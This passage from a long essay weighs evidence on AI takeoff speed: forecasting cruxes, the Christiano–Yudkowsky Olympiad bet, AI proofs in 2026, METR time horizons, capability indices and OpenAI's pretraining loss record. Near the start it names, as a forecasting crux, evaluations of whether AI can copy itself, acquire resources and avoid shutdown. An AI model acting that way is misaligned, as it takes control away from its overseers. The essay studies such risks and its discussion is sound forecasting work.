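The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more systematic version of this exercise, about the risk from AI rather than takeoff speed (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The 22 participants included AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The worried group, all specialists, gave a median chance of 20% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave a median of 0.12%.

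The participants looked for questions that would have an answer by 2030 and would change their estimates as much as possible. To value a question, the researchers needed to know how likely a person thought each answer was, and what that person would believe about the risk afterwards. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20% and thinks some event has a 40% chance of happening. The estimate would rise to 29% if it happened and fall to 14% if it did not. The expected size of the change is

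0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.2 percentage points.

The two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the present 20%, because anyone who expects to become more worried should already be more worried. The answer to a question can also change both groups' estimates a lot without bringing them closer together, so the researchers separately calculated how much of the disagreement each question would remove.

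One of the best cruxes was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Even a top question like this would probably close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups, or one percentage point out of twenty. Neither group moved far towards the other during the project. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance and the worried group a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being.

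## The Mathematical Olympiad bet and later AI progress in mathematics

Christiano and Yudkowsky's only bet concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems, and they must prove their answers. A full solution earns seven points, so the maximum score is 42. About one contestant in twelve wins gold.

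### The terms

Christiano set out the terms in February 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky had said at least 16%. They bet their credibility rather than money. Developers had to build the AI before the contest, so that they could not adjust it to problems they had seen, and it had to work within the contestants' time limits.

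These conditions came from the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build such an AI. Yudkowsky rejected another of its rules, which required developers to publish the AI's code before the contest, because a company might have an AI good enough for gold and not want to publish the code. He stood by his figure for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". That is a slightly different event, since an AI built in the autumn of 2025 would count. The two men left the difference unresolved.

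Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of these contests. He defined the hardest problem as number 6, unless that was a geometry problem, or was an algebra problem and number 3 was about combinatorics (counting and arranging things). In either case, he would use number 3 instead. Programs can solve much Olympiad geometry and some algebra by long calculation. Christiano was most confident that they would fail at combinatorics problems that require a new idea.

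He considered gold a noisier test, because an AI had four attempts and one lucky set of problems might be enough. A reader who had served on the jury of a similar contest gave the example of the 2015 Olympiad, where a specialised program might have scored 35 points on the five easiest problems while being far from able to solve the sixth.

Christiano also said in advance how a gold medal would change his mind. He would raise his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his chance of a hard takeoff, his term here for a fast one, from 30% to perhaps 50%. He reasoned that an early gold would suggest that progress depends more on where people direct their engineering effort and less on gradually building bigger models. He would change these estimates less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems. He gave a 20% chance to a silver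 or bronze medal, which would not change his mind.

### What one bit is worth

The score depends on how much probability each man gave to what happened. If an AI won gold, the likelihood ratio in Yudkowsky's favour would be

0.16 / 0.08 = 2,

which is one bit, since a bit is a doubling of the odds. If no AI won gold, the ratio in Christiano's favour would be

0.92 / 0.84 ≈ 1.095,

or about 0.13 bits. Yudkowsky had said "at least" 16%, so a gold medal would earn him at least one bit. Christiano asked him to commit to a higher number, which would also have increased Christiano's own reward if no AI won. After emailing him, Christiano treated the forecast as exactly 16%.

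A likelihood ratio of 2 is the same as Greenblatt's estimate for the evidence from AI investment, and it would not move anyone with a firm opinion very far. The bet was also likely to produce much less than a bit. On Yudkowsky's own figures, his expected gain was

0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 ≈ 0.05 bits,

so he would have needed about twenty such bets to gain one bit on average. Christiano wished they had a bigger portfolio.

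This arithmetic compares two forecasters, and it is evidence about takeoff only if their numbers followed from their theories. Christiano thought they mostly did not. He described the bet as a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Automated theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate, and few people had invested in it, so his argument that progress is smooth in crowded fields did not apply. He and Yudkowsky were also hopeful about similar methods. Christiano was uneasy that his was the surprising prediction. One reader thought that most people in deep learning would give a probability even higher than 16%, in which case a gold medal would favour them as much as Yudkowsky.

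Christiano's promised update on takeoff is hard to reconcile with this modesty. Going from 30% to 50% changes the odds from 3:7 to 1:1, a factor of 2.3, which is more than the one bit (a factor of 2) he offered Yudkowsky. To be consistent, he should also have lowered his estimate to about 28% if no AI won gold.

### The results of 2024 and 2025

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI systems | Google's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Experimental language models from Google and OpenAI |
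| Score | 28 of 42 | 35 of 42 |
| Score needed for gold | 29 | 35 |
| Problems solved | 1, 2, 4 and 6 | 1 to 5 |
| Time taken | Up to three days on a problem | Within the contest limits |
| Hardest problem under Christiano's rule | 3 | 6 |
| Did an AI solve it? | No | No |

Google's 2024 systems were specialised. People translated the problems into Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and AlphaProof searched for proofs in that language. It solved problem 6, but Christiano's rule counted problem 3 as the hardest because it was about combinatorics and problem 6 was about algebra. The systems solved neither problem 3 nor the other combinatorics problem. If the rule had counted problem 6 as the hardest, only the time limit would have kept the event Christiano gave a 4% chance from happening. He later called the 2024 result a good match for his expectations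 and estimated that such a performance would win gold in 10–20% of years.

In July 2025, models from Google and OpenAI both reached exactly the score needed for gold. They read the problems in ordinary language and wrote ordinary proofs. Olympiad graders marked Google's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its own. Neither model solved problem 6, which was the one that counted under the bet's rule because it was about combinatorics and problem 3 was about number theory. The result surprised even people inside the industry. Alex Wei, who worked on OpenAI's model, recalled in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that when he joined the company he had thought gold in 2025 really unlikely.

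Yudkowsky had written in a comment on Manifold's prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he expected he and Christiano would work out how the bet had settled and hoped they would write it up. Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano posted rules on the same market. He would give no partial credit, and a company could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best one. He would accept the company's own marking if it looked defensible. He also mentioned Yudkowsky's "end of 2025" wording, and said he would have given about a 10% chance to a version that allowed attempts on the 2025 problems until December.

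The July results satisfied the stricter version, so the ambiguity didn't matter. The market resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, and according to a comment on the original post, Christiano confirmed the outcome. Yudkowsky therefore gained his bit. Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem held up, but Yudkowsky had given no number for it, so Christiano gained nothing from it.

AI won gold in one year without solving the hardest problem, and Christiano had promised smaller updates for that case. Even before the contest, he wrote that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. On dates, his forecast of November 2026 goes far beyond the 40% he promised, but he bases it on the automation of AI research, so the change can't be attributed to the Olympiad. It is less clear whether he moved towards 50% on hard takeoff.

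### An early result without a clear jump

AI reached gold-medal standard earlier than most people had expected. The median public forecast for this milestone was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, and 2026 by July 2024. Anyone who had relied on the 2043 forecast had good reason to shorten their timelines, although most of the revision to the forecast came before any AI had reached silver-medal standard.

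The evidence for a jump is much weaker. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (Epoch AI, 2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. The five problems that the models solved were rated 5 to 25, while problem 6 was rated 50. Google's Deep Think model had already solved a problem rated 30 from the American olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The Olympiad usually has two hard problems, so a model that could solve only the easy and medium ones would get four right and usually miss gold. In 2025 there was only one hard problem, so such a model could get five right. Epoch AI concluded that the real advance was in reliability, since each model submitted a single answer to each problem and made no logical errors in the five it solved.

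The change looks bigger if we count only general-purpose language models. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, published before the contest, noted that the best of these models could solve two of the six problems on the 2025 American olympiad. A few months later, the best could solve five of the six at the international olympiad. Part of that difference is due to the unusually easy problems at the international contest.

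One forum post, *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation*, tried to show that the result was on trend. It used METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of 20 minutes at 80% success. The post allowed for nine months of progress, three since o3's release and six because companies have models before they release them. Assuming that the horizon for mathematics doubles every three months, this gives

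20 × 2³ = 160 minutes,

comfortably above the 90 minutes that contestants have for each problem on average. If the horizon doubles every four months, the answer is 95 minutes, which is barely enough. Without the six-month allowance it is 40 minutes at most, and the gold looks early. A reader worried that the post had chosen its assumptions to fit a known result. It is a retrodiction, so it shows that a smooth trend could have produced the gold medal, not that anyone following the trend expected it.

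Christiano had imagined a gold medal as a sign that concentrated effort on one neglected problem could produce faster gains than general progress. AlphaProof fitted that description fairly well but missed gold. OpenAI attributed its gold-medal result to new methods for training general models and said it had done very little work specific to the Olympiad. This makes the medal weaker evidence for the kind of takeoff Christiano had in mind. However, the training method surprised OpenAI's own researchers, which is some evidence that sudden improvements still happen in a crowded field.

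### Mathematics in 2026

The low-end expectation in *Hurtling through 2026*, a set of predictions for the year, was that AI would solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad. AI went much further when OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. The problem asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars in 2000.

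In November, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the Lean version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Byrnes had suggested that this problem might have a short solution. His test for language models is whether a proof rests on a large body of new theory. Counting lines can't settle that, because a formal proof spells out steps that a mathematician would skip, and 99.6% of the lines in this one turned out to be unnecessary.

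Anthropic and OpenAI posted separate proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that the proofs appeared five hours apart. Such close timing is hard to reconcile with one project pulling far ahead of the rest, at least in mathematics.

These results are strong evidence against the view that language models can only repeat what people have already worked out. They are less useful for deciding between Christiano and Yudkowsky. AI went from Olympiad gold to a Millennium problem in little more than a year, which is very fast, but it solved many lesser open problems in between. There was no agreed trend for the difficulty of theorems, as AI Impacts had for the energy of explosives, so we can't say how many years ahead of schedule these proofs were. They also don't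 show that AI improving AI leads to an intelligence explosion. Drawing conclusions about takeoff from progress in mathematics requires a further argument, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has made the best-known one.

### Patel's change of mind

Patel used to expect a longer wait. On the Limitless Podcast he once suggested a 60% chance of human-level general AI by 2040, and in early 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. His main reason was that models lack basic human learning abilities, which makes them less productive than their knowledge suggests. For example, current AI can't master an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person can.

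Patel announced his new view on 13 November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists him among many people who revised their timelines that month after METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Patel cites those findings too, but says the speed of progress in mathematics was a really important update for him.

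Two years earlier, Patel had asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei why language models that know so many fields don't connect ideas across them and make discoveries. It was a good question to ask in advance, and AI has since met that challenge in mathematics by producing hundreds of important results. Patel recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve any problems in a high-school competition in 2024.

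Patel argues that AI research suits these abilities even better than mathematics does. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. Mathematicians want understanding, so an idea like group theory is worth more to them than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and they can use a method without knowing why it works. If progress in AI research comes from trying many combinations of known ideas with great persistence, AI should be very good at it.

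Patel's example is the transformer, whose central mechanism, attention, researchers were already using before 2017. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. This is plausible, but he is judging with hindsight. Researchers in 2015 had many ideas they could have combined, and it is easy to underestimate how hard the right combination was to find once we know what it was.

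Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, so that would be about six times the recent pace. It would still be slower than the software explosion that Erdil and Kokotajlo argue about, in which ten years of progress happen in six months.

### The objections he answered

Eleven days later Patel discussed his critics' replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. One reader who uses AI at work every day had seen nothing like what he described. Patel agreed that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do his video editing. He still thinks the models lack the learning abilities he used to emphasise, but he has changed his mind about how they will get them. He now thinks that if AI becomes excellent at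 the narrow job of AI research, it can produce successors that are better at everything else. So slow progress in ordinary jobs is weak evidence against his new position until AI research is largely automated.

Another critic, Cindy Wu, argued that the hard part of AI research is deciding what to measure. If a developer turns a vague goal into a score, the model may raise the score without getting closer to the goal. Patel answered that good measures already exist. Developers can test how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how quickly it masters a new video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. He added that improvements in learning methods tend to carry over to other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it also works for generating images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics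 and simple programming.

Wu also thought he had overlooked the work of collecting suitable data. Patel had paid for a study of this question with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, which compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement in initial training than better designs did. Much of the gain came from filtering text and generating artificial text, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in other subjects. If that holds inside the companies, AI that can do the researchers' job can also improve the data. This applies less clearly to later training on skilled work, where companies may need people who know the job.

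### Where the comparison with proofs may fail

A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, and a proof that passes stays correct. Results in AI research are seldom so final, because a change that helps a small model may not help a large one, and finding out can require an expensive training run. Patel's own data study used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing, perhaps as much as $100,000, on one question about models that were small by industry standards. An AI can therefore try a million proofs until one passes, but it could test only a few of a million ideas for better training at full size.

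Mathematics also had many open problems, and AI could start with the ones that suited it. For example, an AI that could solve 1% of 10,000 open problems would produce 100 new theorems, and its 9,900 failures would attract little attention. AI developers may instead need to overcome one particular obstacle, such as AI's inability to learn on the job. If that obstacle is among the 99% of problems AI can't solve, solving many smaller ones won't remove it. Patel can answer that training has improved through many small gains that add up, so developers don't need every idea to succeed. This answer is strongest when the goal is to make existing methods more efficient.

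Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, makes a similar distinction in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026). He expects AI to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering behind large training runs, which will make experiments far easier. But he doesn't think this will make the models dramatically different in nature. As engineering gets easier, he expects a shortage of good ideas to become the main limit on progress. Patel and Lambert could therefore see the same rise in research speed and disagree about what it will lead to.

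Feedback is slowest for new concepts. Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, discussed how it can take a century to find out whether a conceptual breakthrough was valuable. Nobody can train an AI by waiting that long for each reward. Success at proving theorems is therefore a poor guide to when superintelligence will arrive if getting there from current models requires a concept of this kind, but a much better one if it requires only a long series of measurable improvements.

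Developers can begin to test this with current systems. They could have AI agents propose training changes based on small experiments, record the expected gain from each, and then count how many still help in a full-sized model. A high success rate would support Patel, particularly if the gains also appeared in skills that nobody had used to select the changes.

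## Whether the curves of AI capability bend upward

Both sides watch graphs of AI ability because their theories imply different shapes. If people keep improving AI at a steady pace, its ability on a suitable scale should double at regular intervals. If AI does a growing share of the research, each doubling should take less time than the one before. Kokotajlo and Christiano both expect this at some stage. The kind of discovery Yudkowsky has in mind would lift the curve abruptly. A new training method can also speed up progress once, without AI accelerating its own development, and ability then grows steadily at the faster rate.

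The table follows an invented measure of ability that starts at 1 and at first doubles in four months.

| Month | Doubling time stays at 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time | One fourfold jump in month 9 | Doubling time drops to 2 months after month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 12 | 8 | 10 | 32 | 8 |
| 18 | 23 | 51 | 91 | 64 |
| 24 | 64 | 415 | 256 | 512 |

After six months, nobody could tell a constant doubling time from a shrinking one, because the results differ by only a few percent. After two years they differ more than sixfold, and if the shrinking continued, ability would become infinite at month 40. The last three columns end within a factor of about two of one another, although the causes are completely different. One can therefore infer little about feedback from a high final score without knowing the path that led to it.

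### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known of these graphs shows METR's time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, combined two collections of programming and machine-learning tasks with 66 new, shorter ones. They timed people with relevant expertise on the tasks and had AI models attempt the same ones. They then fitted a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time people need:

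chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ).

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and b determines how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 50%.

For OpenAI's GPT-5, METR found a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to figures that tdo posted in *tdko's Shortform* (2025). These two points imply that b is about 0.8, and on that curve GPT-5 would succeed at about two thirds of one-hour tasks and a quarter of eight-hour tasks. Task lengths are measured by how long a human takes, and the model may finish much sooner. An eight-hour horizon also does not mean that an AI can replace someone for a working day, since most jobs contain work that is less clearly defined than METR's tasks.

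Kwa and colleagues found in their 2025 paper that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and they thought the pace might have picked up in 2024. Later data confirmed this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from October 2026, cites METR's estimates from an enlarged set of tasks, which put the doubling time at 196 days over 2019–2025 but 131 days since 2023. The 95% confidence intervals, 162 to 223 days and 107 to 161 days, do not quite overlap.

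*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated recent growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027. That slowdown has not happened so far. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months and that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is about one human working week.

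OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes in spring 2025. If horizons had doubled every seven months, the best models a year and a half later would have reached about 11 hours, but METR now finds roughly 40 hours. So progress did speed up, but the trend looks more like a single speedup around 2024 than a doubling time that keeps shrinking.

### Two forecasts that came due

Greenblatt had seen fairly compelling arguments that progress would be very fast in 2025, especially on programming tasks that a computer can check, because developers were about to spend far more on reinforcement learning and complete much larger training runs. He thought this could plausibly produce an eight-hour horizon by the summer. In August, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, lengthened his timelines because developers had scaled up as expected but no very large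 jump had followed. Progress was still perhaps 50% faster than in the past, with the horizon doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 historically.

GPT-5 was 1.8 doublings short of eight hours, or about eight months at the pace of 2025. Greenblatt had described a plausible outcome but had not bet on it, so the miss does not show that he was badly calibrated. The miss was mainly evidence about dates, but it also counted somewhat against the idea that a sudden increase in reinforcement learning would cause a sudden increase in ability, which does bear on takeoff.

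AI models reached the eight-hour horizon about half a year later than expected. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, could do about half of the tasks that take people five hours, and Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026.

By then Cotra had made the opposite mistake. In January 2026, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. The longer trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she had added a little in case progress had sped up. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) already considered the forecast much too conservative. If GPT-6 Astra's result of a working week means 40 hours, it is close to the top of her range. The gap between 24 and 40 hours is still less than one doubling, or under three months at the current pace.

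Someone who revised their timelines after each new model would have lengthened them in August 2025 and shortened them in February 2026. Neither surprise was large enough to be much evidence about the shape of the curve.

### What the ruler can and cannot measure

The horizon's doubling time could shrink even if AI isn't improving AI. Many people expect it to shrink because they think an AI that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should also manage several months. One commenter on a post about the 2026 models had given up this argument, reasoning that a junior programmer who becomes good at projects lasting weeks is still not as good as a senior one at guiding a large project for years.

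Equal steps on a time-horizon graph may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could make progress look faster while models are in the easier range. The best models had passed that range by 2025, so it can't explain the rapid doubling of 2026.

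The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human times, including tasks that some people had failed. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. This is because an error that doubles every horizon moves the whole trend line up without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler notes that the slope could still be distorted if the people who attempted the hardest tasks were also the most skilled, since the human times for those tasks would then be too short. Checking this requires data from METR.

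METR is running out of tasks hard enough to measure the most capable models. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, it needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. In the enlarged set that METR (2026) introduced in January, 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of these and estimated the rest. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval for the half-success length ran from about 5 hours to 66. Understanding AI, a newsletter by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR wrote on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

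Adding longer tasks takes a lot of expert time. If METR wanted three human attempts at each of 30 tasks that take a working month (160 hours), it would need 14,400 hours of expert work, or about seven years for one person. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the best models' horizons would exceed the length of these tasks soon after the experts had finished.

METR published its answer to this problem on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks, a new index of ability, and work that calls for judgment, where success is hard to define. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these judgment tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models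 graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Designing good tests is part of AI research, so the first result bears directly on how far AI can speed up that research. If ability keeps doubling on checkable tasks but stays low on judgment, the time-horizon graph will make feedback look closer than it is. Kapoor, who regards AI as a normal technology, welcomed the more creative tests and said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. The results fit his view, but METR had not measured judgment before, so there is no earlier trend to show how fast models are improving at it.

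Naam (2026) makes a stronger sceptical argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares data on OpenAI's and Google's internal use of AI with time horizons extrapolated from general benchmark scores. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not matter much for takeoff, because a horizon that is 33 times shorter but doubles just as fast is only five doublings behind, or a year and a half at 3.6 months each. More importantly, Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply. Four months is a short time over which to judge a growth rate, but company records of real work are better evidence about feedback than another set of test tasks.

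### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the spring of 2026

The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, covers a wider range of abilities by combining results from dozens of benchmarks. When two models have taken some of the same benchmarks, Epoch AI can use their results to estimate how hard those benchmarks are relative to one another, and then place both models on one scale even where they took different ones. A new model can therefore score higher than its predecessors even after the older benchmarks have become too easy. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. GPT-5 scores 150 by definition, and nobody can say whether going from 140 to 150 is the same gain in intelligence as going from 150 to 160.

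According to Epoch AI's record of the leading models, the best score on its index rose from 150 in August 2025 to 158.55 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, a rate of about 15 points a year. The index had bent upwards earlier. Progress sped up on three of the four measures of ability that Epoch AI examined around 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. The fourth measure, which used programming problems that allow five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their new training at this kind of problem. If so, the acceleration came from a new method and was largest where developers applied it.

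The next dispute about whether the curve was bending upward began with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. It came two months after Opus 4.6 but represented about six months of progress on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) weighs four explanations for the jump.

| Explanation | What should follow |
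|---|---|
| A fluke, or Anthropic catching up with its competitors | The next models return to the old trend |
| An unusually large training run | A higher level, then the old slope |
| AI has learned general skills for long tasks | Scores on such tasks keep accelerating |
| AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Progress keeps accelerating more widely |

Todd considered the first two most plausible. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times as large. AI assistance also looked too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's staff thought Mythos made them about four times as productive, but Greenblatt's estimate was closer to 1.6 times. Todd calculated that this would speed up overall AI progress by a factor of only about 1.2, while the jump required a factor of three. Anthropic wrote that the gains it could identify came from human research.

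When Naam converted Anthropic's scores to the public ECI scale, Mythos came out at about 161, close to the industry's trend. A commenter pointed out that both graphs used Anthropic's data and that Naam had only put them beside models from other companies, correcting Todd's guess that Anthropic's index contained more programming tasks and the public one more mathematics. GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 158.55 a month earlier, so at 15 points a year the trend stood at about 160 when Mythos appeared. Mythos was a leap for Anthropic but only about one point, or a month, ahead of the industry.

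This episode is a better test than most because Todd listed in advance what to watch over the following months. He asked whether the next models would also be above trend. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos, returned to Anthropic's earlier trend, as one would expect if size explained the jump. He also asked whether Anthropic's revenue would keep growing tenfold a year or slow to OpenAI's three- to fourfold. By the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed to about 47% a quarter, or 4.7-fold if sustained for a year, which is much closer to OpenAI's rate.

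Yet Anthropic's progress did not return to its old pace. Cotra reported METR's finding that the company's internal index rose about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before. The cause is a question for METR's study of the company. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replotted the index and found that a jump with Mythos fits the data well if the slope afterwards is also about 1.6 times as steep. The explanations in Todd's table are therefore compatible, since a larger model can raise the index once and then help researchers make faster progress afterwards.

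The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, doubts that AI assistance is needed to explain even the steeper slope. On the public index, OpenAI's models roughly doubled their rate of improvement in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody credited AI agents with the change in 2024, because the agents were not good enough. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI. If compounding feedback had been added to the earlier speed-up, one might expect the industry's best scores to be rising four times as fast as before 2024, and they are not. This argument is strongest against a large effect of AI assistance on the public record so far, and weaker for unreleased models, which the index leaves out.

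### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token of a text from the tokens before it. To measure the loss, a developer gives the model text it has not seen and notes the probability p that it assigned to each token that really came next. Then

loss = the average of −ln p.

If a model always gave the right token a probability of 1, its loss would be 0. No model can reach 0 on real text, because real text is partly unpredictable. Developers can use loss to compare models over many years, because the same test text doesn't become too easy.

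AI companies usually keep these figures secret. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record on 22 November 2026, hoping that developers would adopt common limits based partly on loss. Each developer would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI's behavior well enough. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most methods in AI harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The last column here converts them into the probability that a model typically assigns to the right token, assuming that OpenAI used natural logarithms.

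| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed 13 models for METR, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that point and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would instead suggest that progress in loss slows down if computing power grows steadily, because each further reduction takes a larger multiple of computing power than the last.

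This is the clearest upward bend in any of the measures, but it is not a jump. The steeper line falls by 0.09 in its first seven months, which would have taken about four years at the earlier pace. Several models contributed to that fall. Even if a single model had been responsible, four years is well below the ten-year threshold that AI Impacts used when it counted jumps in other technologies.

The bend could also have come from OpenAI making up for lost time, so it doesn't prove feedback. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company failed for two years to make larger pretraining runs work. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then OpenAI also had far more computing power than its earlier models had used, so it could scale up several times in quick succession. gw calls this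 catch-up explanation the hypothesis to beat and thinks METR should have discussed it.

The figures give this some support. Between GPT-4, in March 2023, and the model at 0.76, roughly three and a half years later, loss fell by 0.15, or about 0.043 a year. The recent pace is less than four times this average. The factor of seven is so large partly because loss had barely fallen in the years before the bend. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4 on this measure almost three years later. Catching up can't continue indefinitely, so if gw is right, loss should soon fall more slowly. If AI is increasingly responsible, loss should keep falling this fast or fall even faster. There are too few models since February to tell yet which is happening.

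Toby Ord suspects the shape comes from how OpenAI measured loss. The sample of code was small, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, which can alter the average loss per token. According to the blog, this probably doesn't explain the bend. A change made in 2024 would also be an odd cause for a break in 2026.

A larger problem is that loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 15 points a year, that 22-point gap is about a year and a half of progress. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) found that downloadable models with equal loss still improved over time, about half as fast as the best downloadable models overall. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*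 (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI, argues against basing limits on loss alone, partly because loss omits reinforcement learning.

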